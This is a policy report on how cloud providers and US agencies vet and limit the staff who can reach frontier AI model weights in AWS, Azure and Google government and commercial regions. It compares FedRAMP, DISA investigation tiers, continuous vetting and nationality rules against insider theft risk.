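# Personnel access controls and insider risk for frontier model weights in partner clouds

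## Where model weights sit in a partner cloud and who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make some of the most capable ("frontier") models, keep copies of their weights in partner clouds as well as on their own machines. Partner clouds are the data centres of cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and placing copies there lets customers use the models alongside the rest of their data. Some copies go into a government region, a separate part of a commercial cloud that the provider reserves for government work and runs under stricter staffing rules.

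Personnel access controls are the rules on who may work in a partner cloud that holds model weights and what they may access. They include background investigations, security clearances, nationality requirements, supervision, and systems that require two people to approve an action. These controls are meant to limit insider risk, which is the risk that someone with authorised access at the developer, the cloud provider, a supplier or a customer causes harm on purpose, under pressure or through carelessness. US agencies wrote most of these rules to protect government data. The rules protect model weights only because the weights happen to be stored in the same place, which explains many of their strengths and gaps.

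### Why nobody can take a stolen copy back

A company can't cancel stolen model weights as it would a stolen password, because the copy works on any suitable hardware without anyone's permission. The developer can't switch the copy off, patch it or see how it is used. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and algorithmic work. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which someone competent might infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The prices and models are now old, but making a frontier model still costs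 vastly more than running a stolen one. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which RAND thought would make copying easier to notice or prevent, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it. Several terabytes crossing a monitored network link are conspicuous, but a technician beside the machine could carry them out on a drive that fits in a pocket. This is why it helps that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, lets no storage medium leave its data centres until staff have destroyed or sanitised it.

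### From the training cluster to the classified region

Anthropic sells Claude, its family of models, through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. Claude is a convenient example because AWS has described in some detail how Bedrock works.

Model weights start out on the training cluster, where the AI chips hold them unencrypted in memory while they work and the training software saves copies to storage at intervals. The developer owns those files and controls the keys to them. If the developer rents the machines from AWS, nobody at AWS can log in to the host machines or read the memory of a customer's running instance, according to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*. The same guide suggests that customers with very sensitive data consider shutting out their own operators as well. This is sensible because the people closest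 to the weights at this stage are the developer's own researchers and infrastructure engineers.

The developer then uploads the finished weights to an escrow account, and AWS handles the later steps alone. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes a dedicated deployment account for each developer, which the developer cannot access. AWS presents this as reassurance to customers that Anthropic cannot read their prompts, but the same restriction also keeps Anthropic from reaching its own weights, whatever its contract may let it audit.

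Poolside, a smaller developer that sells through Bedrock, tells its customers that the deployment account stores models in encrypted form. Bedrock has to decrypt the weights whenever it starts a new serving machine, with nobody from the developer present. So AWS's systems, and the people who control them, must be able to decrypt the weights regardless of who formally owns the key.

On the serving machines, which run in an account operated by AWS, the weights are again unencrypted in chip memory while the model is answering requests. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes Bedrock's newer serving engine, in which the machines have no remote-login tools and the system accepts only software with a verified signature. Engineers therefore have no console from which to copy files, but the design still relies on trusting the people who write, approve and sign the software.

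In a post for government customers, AWS wrote that no operator, its own or a developer's, can reach model weights "during inference", meaning while the model is producing answers. Read literally, this promise doesn't cover uploading the weights, storing them or loading them onto a new machine. Ordinary access rules presumably govern those stages. AWS says it generally gives each employee access only to the systems a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. It also says that sensitive operations need approval from more than one person, and that separate teams run monitoring and access control.

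AWS hosts Claude models in its commercial regions first. AWS GovCloud (US), its government cloud for unclassified work, consists of two regions, one in the west and one in the east. When customers there began using Claude Opus 4.8 in the summer of 2026, AWS (2026) told administrators to grant permissions for the model in both regions, because a request that enters in the west may run in either. The weights therefore have to be in both, in addition to the commercial copies. AWS still runs the serving account, but it staffs GovCloud with US citizens working on US soil. An administrator must accept the licence for Opus 4.8 in a linked commercial account, because GovCloud offers no way to accept it directly. This moves no weights, but it puts one administrative step outside GovCloud.

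Classified regions hold further copies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced the service in the company's Top Secret cloud in January 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) records that Bedrock reached the AWS Secret-East region that November with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a government version of the model. These regions are isolated from the public internet, so someone inside has to load the weights and eventually delete them. An Anthropic engineer without a clearance cannot go in to check either step.

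OpenAI's models have spread further. Microsoft runs them as its own service in its Azure cloud. In an early design, Microsoft connected customers in Azure Government, its government region, to the models through commercial Azure over its backbone network, so the weights were outside the government region. Microsoft has since brought copies inside, adding three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, to Azure Government in September, according to its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Terra and Luna had reached both of AWS's GovCloud regions two weeks earlier, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was meanwhile offering all three to federal agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise. Three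 companies thus provide Terra and Luna to the US government, each with its own staff and its own way of controlling them.

Gemini can run on Google Distributed Cloud, a set of machines that can be installed in the customer's own building. The air-gapped version has no connection to Google or the internet, so Google's engineers cannot log in from outside. Running Gemini there means delivering the weights to the customer's site, where the machines must hold both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it. The people who work near those machines every day may be employed by the customer or a contractor.

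### Which models run at which level

US agencies rely on two grading schemes when they choose a cloud service. FedRAMP assesses and authorises cloud services for federal agencies; its former High baseline is now called Class D. The Pentagon has its own Impact Levels (IL), which run from IL2 for public data to IL6 for data classified up to Secret. Both schemes base their grades on the sensitivity of the government data a service will handle, and neither grades how hard the model's weights would be to steal.

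A service can hold an authorisation that a particular model on it lacks. In November 2026 AWS listed Bedrock as certified at Class D, and AWS's *DoD CC SRG* lists it as approved at every level through IL6. Both entries cover Bedrock as a whole, and AWS refers GovCloud customers to a separate list for the status of individual models. In a June 2026 newsletter, AWS (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as authorised at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, but Claude Opus 4.8 only as available. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) had announced approval at the same three levels for the Claude models of that time.

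| Model | Where | Announced | Status in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 | AWS Secret-East | November 2025 | Available |
| GPT-5.4 | AWS GovCloud | June 2026 | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AWS GovCloud | June 2026 | Available |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Luna | AWS GovCloud | August 2026 | Generally available |
| Grok 4.6 | AWS GovCloud | August 2026 | Available |
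| Claude Fable 5.1 | AWS GovCloud | September 2026 | Generally available |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | Azure Government | September 2026 | Available |

AWS (2026) serves SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 in both GovCloud regions. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable frontier model when AWS (2026) announced it. At launch, AWS named no authorisation level for Fable 5.1 and Microsoft named none for GPT-5.6, though approvals may have followed. Microsoft (2025) reported that by April 2025 Azure OpenAI as a whole was authorised at every classification level, including Top Secret.

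A missing authorisation matters a great deal to an agency because it limits the data the agency may send, but it matters less for protecting the weights. GovCloud's citizens-only staffing rule applies to the region, so it covered Fable 5.1 from the day the model arrived, regardless of whether it was authorised.

In May 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS, to put their AI on its classified networks at IL6 and what it calls IL7. DefenseScoop (2026) linked Anthropic's absence from the list to a contract dispute over ethical limits on the use of AI in warfare and surveillance, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company lost in court that September. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants,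 but not Anthropic* that other models were to replace Claude on the classified networks. A replaced model's weights stay in place until somebody deletes them, and a developer that cannot enter the account has to take the operator's word that they have been deleted.

### Insiders by position and by motive

Which insiders pose the most risk depends on the copy of the weights. The developer's staff have the easiest access during training but none to Bedrock's deployment accounts. After the handover, the main concern is cloud engineers, especially those who can change the serving software, access rules or storage. Data centre and hardware staff, including a supplier's repair technicians, can touch the machines without having an account on them. AWS requires anyone requesting physical access to specify which layer of the data centre they need to enter and for how long.

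Customer administrators are the hardest group to classify because their access depends on the deployment. On Bedrock, they can let colleagues use a model but never handle the weight file. They could still collect the model's outputs in bulk to train an imitation, and RAND includes mimicry of the weights among the risks it studied. On an air-gapped system in their own building, they may work a few metres from the disks that hold the weights.

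An insider in any of these positions may be malicious, coerced or careless. A malicious insider acts for money, revenge or a cause. A coerced one acts under threat, perhaps against relatives abroad. A careless one might misconfigure a storage account or approve a change without reading it. AWS refers to the last two cases when it says its zero-access services protect customer data from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure".

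Background investigators look for dishonesty and vulnerability to pressure, but they can do very little to prevent mistakes by a conscientious engineer at the end of a long shift. A serving machine that allows no logins keeps out thieves, blackmail victims and tired engineers. Requiring a second person's approval catches many mistakes and most lone thieves, unless the approver is complicit or approves requests out of habit.

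### RAND's scale and the copies outside the fence

Most writing on the security of weights borrows its terms from RAND's 2024 report. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior information security staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. They listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights. They included a vector if they found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that had never become public. They then asked which attackers could carry out each one.

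The attackers fall into five classes by resources and skill, and the five Security Levels (SL) follow the same steps. A developer at a given level could probably stop attackers of the matching class:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who take opportunities as they find them.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by the leading state cyber services.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those services.

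Placing insiders at SL3 fits a disgruntled employee acting alone, but it can mislead when an intelligence service that has made the model a top priority recruits that employee, who is then part of an SL5 operation. A later draft standard for SL5 addresses this problem. RAND's list includes it under human intelligence, a category that covers bribery, extortion and planting an agent as a job applicant. Each additional person with access to the weights gives attackers another person to bribe, threaten or impersonate.

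RAND urged developers to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and to consolidate copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. It thought this was feasible because most work with a model does not require read access to the whole file. An interface that returns answers and resists copying is usually enough. The experts' judgements about who could do what are from 2024 and have aged, as have the models they considered, but the reasoning for limiting the number of people with access still holds.

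Partner clouds make it harder to limit the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can reach them. Each new region adds copies, and each new provider adds a workforce. RAND addressed its measures to the AI companies themselves and did not cover government action. An AI company can shorten its own access lists, but it can't decide how many engineers at Amazon or Microsoft work on the serving system.

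Government regions partly address this problem, but only for some copies of the weights. GovCloud's citizenship rule applies to the people who run GovCloud, not to those who run Amazon's commercial regions or other companies' clouds, where there are also copies of Opus 4.8, or to those with access to the original files at Anthropic. Even a special version such as Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 began as a file on the developer's side. The rule works as intended for government data, since a spy who wants an agency's prompts has to go where the agency sends them. However, someone who wants to steal the weights can target a less strictly guarded copy.

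## Background investigations and clearances for cloud staff

Cloud providers must vet the staff of a government region to a level that depends on each person's job and the sensitivity of the government's data. FedRAMP leaves most of the detail to the provider and the agency buying the service, while the Pentagon specifies an investigation for each Impact Level. Both start from two controls, PS-2 and PS-3, in the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

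### From a job title to an authorised service

Under PS-2 in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, the provider gives every position a risk designation and sets the screening required for it. Under PS-3, the provider screens people before giving them access to the system, and rescreens them under conditions that the organisation defines. Each control is only a few lines long, and its effect depends almost entirely on how someone fills in the details it leaves open.

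Federal agencies designate a position's risk level using a method from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), based on the duties, how closely the work is supervised, how sensitive the information is and how widely misconduct could do damage. The Pentagon extends this method to cloud companies through the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks. DISA expects a provider to show that its job categories are equivalent to OPM's. For example, a position maintaining the storage from which Bedrock loads model weights might be designated moderate risk, and that designation determines which background investigation the engineer undergoes.

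An accredited outside assessor tests whether the cloud provider has a screening process and follows it, but doesn't investigate the engineers again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements* lists personnel as one of ten general readiness items for the Pentagon, along with others such as network addressing and data location.

Finally, an official authorises the service. For Pentagon work, DISA grants a provisional authorisation. Under the procurement rule *239.7602-1 General*, contracting officers may, with some exceptions, buy cloud services only from providers that DISA has authorised at the right level. Providers therefore generally have to follow the guide to sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

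### What FedRAMP High leaves open

FedRAMP's current text has the same screening controls for its High baseline, now Class D, as for its Moderate baseline, now Class C. The only personnel control that Class D adds is automation that sends notice of a departure or disables the leaver's access.

In both classes, people who handle information that needs special protection must have access authorisations tied to official government duties and meet any extra criteria the organisation sets. Neither class includes NIST's optional controls on clearances or citizenship.

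FedRAMP asks providers only to describe their screening. An agency that wants federal background investigations must require them in its request for bids, and may pay more as a result. A model's FedRAMP High authorisation therefore says almost nothing about whether anyone investigated the engineers who run it.

Until this year, FedRAMP set some of the values in PS-3 itself. It called for a new investigation every five years for Top Secret clearances and high-impact public trust positions, every ten years for Secret clearances, and none for most lower-risk positions. In April 2026 it proposed updating these intervals. Two months later, *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that FedRAMP was removing the vast majority of its assigned values, and PS-3 no longer has any.

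FedRAMP reasoned that a minimum requirement tends to become the most that providers commit to. For example, if it requires a task at least every 30 days, providers commit to 30 days even where they do the task daily. This argument is good for routine technical work such as scanning for software flaws, but weaker for background investigations, because a commercial employer usually checks a person once, at hiring, and has no better practice to commit to.

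Schellman's *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024), by a firm that assesses cloud providers, recorded that FedRAMP gave providers four hours at Moderate and one hour at High to cut off a departing employee's access. The Pentagon's own limits were the same day for a dismissal and up to five working days for a resignation, but it let providers use FedRAMP's figures instead. FedRAMP's current text lets providers set their own limit, though many will probably keep the one-hour limit. Five working days is a long time to leave an unhappy engineer with access to model weights, because a stolen copy cannot be recalled.

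A newer type of certification, 20x, goes further in the same direction. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) replaces much of the old control list with outcomes that a provider must demonstrate, none of them devoted to screening staff. PS-2 and PS-3 appear only as related controls under two indicators on limiting users to the resources they need and granting privileges only when needed.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP's new rules have applied to new 20x certifications since July and will apply to the older type, Rev5, from January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications in June 2027 and expects existing Rev5 certifications to end by 2029.

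FedRAMP wants 20x to encourage providers to sell the government their ordinary commercial services instead of building special versions. Fewer government versions would mean fewer copies of model weights to guard, but agencies would then use copies in commercial regions, where the provider's own hiring checks may be the only screening staff receive.

### The Pentagon's tiers

The Pentagon relies on tiered investigations, which are US government background investigations graded from Tier 1, the lightest, to Tier 5, the deepest. DISA set these minimums in the January 2025 version of its guide, known as V1R2:

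| Impact Level | Position at the cloud provider | Minimum investigation |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Access to public data | Tier 1 |
| IL4 | Access to controlled unclassified data | Tier 2 |
| IL5 | No access to customer data | Tier 2 |
| IL5 | Access to customer data | Tier 4 |
| IL5 | National-security position, moderate risk | Tier 3 |
| IL6 | Impact on one or several agencies | Tier 3 with a Secret clearance |
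| IL6 | Government-wide or worldwide impact | Tier 5 |

Tiers 2 and 4 are for public trust positions, in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government without harming national security. Tiers 3 and 5 are for national-security positions, so the tier numbers don't form a single scale. IL5 appears three times because it covers both controlled unclassified data and unclassified national-security systems.

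DISA's rules also cover people who never log in. Cleaners and maintenance workers need a Tier 2 investigation to work unescorted around IL4 and IL5 equipment, and a Tier 3 investigation at IL6. If a shared room requires a deeper investigation for entry, that requirement applies instead. An IL6 provider must also have at least five people with Tier 5 investigations, so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government.

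A provider can avoid putting every administrator through the deeper investigation by pairing a supervising administrator with a subordinate. At IL5, where the pair has access to customer data, the supervisor needs a Tier 4 investigation and the subordinate only a Tier 2. At IL6, for work with government-wide impact, the supervisor needs a Tier 5 and the subordinate a Tier 3. The pairing applies where the system grants administrators privileges only for the duration of a task ("just-in-time") or only those the task requires ("just enough").

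Under OPM's method, a high-risk position may drop to moderate risk if someone in a high-risk position reviews the work. This makes staffing easier, since one deeply vetted engineer can presumably supervise several others.

How much protection this gives depends on what the supervisor does, and DISA's personnel rules specify the tiers for the pair but not the supervision. Requiring the supervisor to approve each session through the system before it starts comes close to dual authorization, in which a system blocks an action until two authorized people approve it. A supervisor who reads the logs the next morning may identify a thief, but only after the weights are gone. The pairing also leaves nobody overseeing the supervisor, who has the most access.

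### The revision of June 2026

DISA issued a new version of the guide, V1R7, on 30 June 2026. *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), by InfusionPoints, a consultancy that prepares cloud companies for assessment, reports that Tier 3 is now the baseline for provider staff with system access at IL4, IL5 and IL6. It also reports that, under the new guide, all provider personnel with access to the information systems "ARE CONSIDERED ADMINISTRATORS". Developers, analysts, contractors, outside vendors and on-call engineers may all fall under this rule if they have meaningful access to the system.

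This replaces a public trust investigation with a national-security one for IL4 staff and for IL5 staff without access to customer data. The effect is less clear for IL5 staff with that access, who previously needed Tier 4. A new baseline would normally leave deeper requirements in place, but InfusionPoints doesn't mention Tier 4. If Tier 3 has replaced it, these staff now undergo a different and in some ways shallower investigation.

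The wider definition of an administrator should help protect model weights. The old approach encouraged providers to list their privileged accounts and vet the holders, which could miss a support engineer who gets emergency access. InfusionPoints advises companies to trace every route to privileged access, including shared tools and support queues.

However, a definition based on access is hard to apply to Bedrock's newer serving machines, which nobody can log in to. An engineer might write the serving software in a commercial office and never connect to the government region where it runs. DISA wrote in V1R2 that it was also concerned with people whose responsibilities can affect a system's security, so an assessor could apply the investigation requirement to this engineer. On a narrower reading of "access", the engineer would need no federal investigation.

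Providers don't have to meet the new baseline all at once. InfusionPoints advises them to record each gap in a remediation plan and agree interim access with the authorising official, so some people without a Tier 3 investigation are probably still working in these regions. The consultancy also wants the Pentagon to phase the requirements in. It sells help with this problem, but its main point is fair, since a company can't order a federal investigation itself the way it can switch on an encryption setting.

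### What investigators examine and how long they take

A background investigation gathers facts about a person. A security clearance is a separate government decision, based on those facts, that the person is eligible for access to classified information. An engineer can therefore have a completed Tier 3 investigation for IL4 work without holding a clearance, as InfusionPoints notes.

For both Tier 3 and Tier 5 investigations, the applicant has traditionally filled in the SF-86, a long questionnaire covering past homes and jobs, criminal history, drug use, debts, and foreign relatives, contacts and business interests. In a Tier 3, investigators mostly check records. They run fingerprints, look at credit and federal files, confirm employment and education, and generally interview the applicant only if something needs explaining. In a Tier 5, the basis for a Top Secret clearance, they always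 interview the applicant and also speak to people such as neighbours, colleagues and former spouses.

The questions about foreign ties are a good reason to prefer a national-security investigation for people near model weights. Investigators may learn that an engineer's parents live in a country whose intelligence service could threaten the parents. They are also likely to notice large unexplained debts or lies about past employment. They can do much less about an engineer with a clean record who becomes bitter two years later, or whom a foreign service first approaches after the investigation.

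The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reports that moderate-risk cases (including Secret clearances) averaged 57 days and high-risk cases (including Top Secret clearances) averaged 82 days in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (*Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, 2026). The averages fall to 49 and 67 days if the slowest tenth of cases is excluded, as the council used to do.

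Cloud employees wait longer than this, because someone also has to prepare the case and then decide it. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported totals for defence contractors of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret early in the fiscal year. Later figures from ClearanceJobs were worse:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
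| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

More than half of the wait comes after the investigation ends. All these numbers are approximate. The same council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) lists the investigations at 40 and 60 days, well below the main report's figures for the same quarter. Jones, in *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found 86% of the government timeliness statistics it analysed to be inaccurate. GAO has also found that agencies missed their targets in nearly every phase of the clearance process.

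Slow vetting can help or harm the security of weights. A provider that can't quickly replace its cleared engineers has a reason to keep the team small, as RAND recommends, but also a reason to request access for new staff before their vetting is complete.

According to the Performance Accountability Council, roughly 80% of workers across the government start on a preliminary decision while the full investigation continues, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The decision typically rests on clean forms, fingerprints and a few of the most productive checks. It takes about 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 for high-risk ones. If an agency accepts the same arrangement for cloud staff, a new engineer could work near the weights for months before investigators interview any neighbours.

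Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Jones gives DCSA's price for a Tier 5 investigation as $5,890, or $6,240 under the Pentagon's schedule, which includes the clearance decision. Both sums are trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The agency that orders the investigation pays for it, so the provider mainly loses the work that goes undone during the wait.

The Performance Accountability Council is also replacing the five investigation tiers with three, and every agency that conducts investigations is due to offer the new versions by the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The new moderate tier is to cover moderate-risk public trust positions and positions that need a Secret clearance, which now fall under Tiers 2 and 3 respectively. DISA will have to restate its baseline using the new tiers, and some of the difference between its 2025 and 2026 rules may disappear.

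### Vetting after the first day

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people after a fixed number of years. DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, in favour of continuous vetting. Under continuous vetting, computers check records such as arrests and credit reports and alert security staff, who decide whether to investigate further. Agencies can also add their own information.

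Smith (2026), in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reported that defence contractor staff enrolled in continuous vetting must also now submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Holders of a Secret clearance used to be reinvestigated every ten years, so they now report on themselves twice as often, though without a full new investigation each time.

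Continuous vetting is an improvement because an engineer's arrest no longer has to go unnoticed for years, but its alerts are useful only if someone follows them up. Alerts awaiting further investigation at DCSA tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk as poor, citing delays in improving continuous vetting.

Continuous vetting coverage also depends on the type of position. National-security staff are already enrolled at an intermediate level of the service, but only 54% of staff in non-sensitive public trust positions were enrolled by mid-2026. Under V1R2, most cloud staff at IL4 and IL5 held non-sensitive public trust positions. Moving them to Tier 3 should therefore bring more of them under continuous vetting, which may matter more than the deeper initial investigation.

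Even if all staff are enrolled, the vetting system depends on trouble that leaves a record. An engineer who copies weights for political reasons may have perfect credit, and someone under threat has a strong reason not to report it. In some known cases of theft, the people responsible held clearances at the time. The system also does not detect the copying itself, which requires monitoring inside the cloud.

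### Clearing the company at IL6

A provider that wants to host Secret data must have a facility clearance or show that it can obtain one. A facility clearance is a determination that a company is eligible to handle classified information. DISA also requires the people who manage the service, including top-level corporate management, to be cleared. InfusionPoints cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean every executive, because who needs a clearance depends on how the company is owned and who controls it.

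To be cleared, a company needs a government sponsor and a contract that involves classified work. Officials then check it for foreign ownership, control or influence, and may require changes before they approve it. Once cleared, the company must run an insider threat programme and report damaging information about its cleared employees.

The facility clearance addresses a risk that investigations of individual staff miss. An honest engineer may follow an improper instruction from a manager who is under pressure from a foreign shareholder. Examining who owns and directs the company gives the government some chance of detecting that pressure. However, the clearance applies to the cloud provider. When AWS runs Claude in a Secret region, DISA's guide requires nothing comparable of Anthropic, which keeps the original copy of the weights.

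The Pentagon may extend part of this scrutiny to companies without clearances. The National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to make contractors and subcontractors disclose foreign interests if their defence contracts exceed $5 million. Commercial services would generally be exempt, though an official could require disclosure for contracts that involve sensitive data or systems. An AI model sold through a commercial cloud might well be exempt, so the proposal's effect on such models would depend largely on how often officials required disclosure.

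### Government data sets the tier

None of these rules depends on how much a model would be worth to a thief. AWS put Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 in its Secret region in November 2025 and the much newer Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud ten months later. A thief would presumably want the older model less, but staff in the Secret region have at least a Tier 3 investigation and a Secret clearance. In GovCloud, a Tier 2 investigation was enough for many staff until the summer of 2026. V1R7 has narrowed the gap in investigations, but GovCloud staff still don't need clearances for IL4 or IL5 work.

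Under the old IL5 rule, an engineer with access to customer data needed a Tier 4 investigation, while one without it needed only a Tier 2. On Bedrock, customer data consists of prompts and answers, but the weights belong to the developer. An engineer who managed the stored weights but never saw a prompt could have qualified for the lighter investigation, despite having access to the most valuable file in the region. Counting everyone with system access as an administrator largely fixes this.

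Wide use of a model across government could indirectly raise the investigation tier required for the staff who work on it. At IL6, a position with government-wide impact requires Tier 5, and an engineer on a service that dozens of agencies use might well hold such a position. An engineer on a service that only one office uses wouldn't need Tier 5 on those grounds, even if the model were extremely capable.

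The background investigation rules are still useful for protecting model weights, because dishonesty and hidden debts matter whether the target is a military plan or a model. Their weak points are who gets investigated and how thoroughly, since an intelligence service may offer far more for a frontier model than for anything a typical IL4 customer stores.

Officials could correct this without new legislation. DISA lets the Pentagon office that uses a service (the "mission owner") demand more than the minimum where there are additional risks. A federal regulation also allows agencies to apply national-security designations to contractor positions as far as the law permits. An agency could use these powers to require Tier 5 investigations for the few people who can reach stored weights or sign serving software.

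Mission owners have little reason to do so. They must arrange the investigations and their funding through their own contracts, while much of the benefit would go to an AI developer whose weights also sit in other regions. The developer has the strongest interest, but DISA's rules give it no say in the designation. The provider could set stricter screening itself, since FedRAMP now lets it fill in most of the blanks in the security controls, but it would then have to find staff who meet that standard.

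## Nationality rules for cloud staff

A nationality rule considers only whether an engineer has the required legal status, whereas a background investigator can weigh the engineer's foreign relatives against everything else in the file. A provider can apply the rule in a day by checking documents, but a Tier 3 investigation takes months. The drawback is that the rule's effect depends entirely on its wording, and lawmakers, journalists and even cloud companies regularly confuse four different rules.

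### Four rules that exclude different people

A citizens-only rule admits only U.S. citizens. A U.S.-person rule also admits permanent residents (green card holders) and certain protected immigrants, such as refugees. A named-country rule excludes only citizens of listed countries, usually China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A location rule excludes anyone working from a listed country, regardless of citizenship.

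Each rule gives a different answer for some of these engineers:

| Engineer | Citizens only | U.S. persons only | No citizens of named countries | Nobody located in named countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in China, now solely a U.S. citizen, in Seattle | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Chinese citizen with a green card, in Seattle | Excluded | Admitted | Excluded | Admitted |
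| Indian citizen on a work visa, in Seattle | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| U.S. citizen working in Shanghai | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Citizen of both the United States and Iran, in Texas | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded | Admitted |

None of the rules excludes the first engineer, even though the authorities in China could threaten any parents the engineer may have there. A citizens-only rule would admit the fourth, an American whose home and laptop Chinese police could search. To exclude this engineer, a provider has to add a location rule.

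Congress came close to adopting a named-country rule for the Pentagon's clouds. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), a proposal to the House of Representatives, would have barred citizens of any "foreign country of concern", even if an American supervised them. Its heading refers to people who are not citizens of the United States "or allied countries", which would include a Swiss engineer, but its operative text would not have barred one. That text also makes no exception for citizens of a listed country who are also U.S. citizens, as the last row of the table reflects. It would even have barred citizens of listed countries from receiving performance metrics or access logs.

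The defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 contains a related ban, but published accounts disagree about whom it covers. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), written for government contractors, describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries, in terms very close to Stefanik's. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations. ProPublica described it as covering anyone "based in" those countries and, a few paragraphs later, individuals "from" them.

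The law is probably better read as a ban based on location than one based on citizenship. It led to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), which concerns contractors "located in countries of concern". A Chinese citizen with a green card living in Seattle could keep working under a location ban but not under a citizenship ban.

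The Pentagon's wording is no clearer. ProPublica reported that in September 2025 the Pentagon changed its guide for cloud providers to allow only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on its systems. "From" could refer to citizenship, birthplace or current location, and a careful compliance lawyer would probably advise a company to require staff to meet the rule in all three senses.

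### Limits by Impact Level

DISA sets no nationality limit at IL2, so a foreign citizen may work on systems that hold the Pentagon's public data. At IL4 and IL5, staff must be U.S. persons or non-citizen nationals, who are mostly people born in American Samoa. At IL6, they must be U.S. citizens. FedRAMP's baselines contain no nationality limit.

These limits apply to anyone with access to the systems or the data, so an engineer who manages stored weights at IL4 or IL5 must be a U.S. person even if they never see a prompt.

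The June 2026 revision of the guide appears to have kept these limits. InfusionPoints calls citizenship and residency restrictions an established feature of IL4 to IL6, and lists U.S. citizenship among the extra requirements at IL6. The revision may still have tightened the rule indirectly. The government normally fills positions that require a Tier 3 investigation with citizens. If agencies are reluctant to order these investigations for green card holders, IL4 and IL5 could become citizens-only in practice.

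DISA borrowed its definition of a U.S. person from the arms export regulations. Those regulations are meant to stop foreigners from learning how American weapons work, and they count permanent residents as U.S. persons. The Pentagon's guide doesn't address the separate question of whether a permanent resident can be trusted with unsupervised access to a frontier model.

The lack of any nationality limit at IL2 matters most for the weights, because commercial regions hold copies of the same models. The Pentagon's rules would allow a Chinese or Russian citizen whom GovCloud would turn away to administer a commercial region that handles only public data. AWS may well restrict such work through its own hiring and access policies, but it makes a public promise about staff nationality for GovCloud and not for its commercial regions.

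### What the providers promise

AWS goes further than IL4 and IL5 require. One of its guides describes the GovCloud regions as "logically and physically administered exclusively by AWS personnel that are U.S. citizens", and its FAQ describes them as "maintained by U.S. citizens only". However, an AWS page on arms export rules describes GovCloud as "managed solely by US Persons on US soil" and defines U.S. persons as citizens and green card holders.

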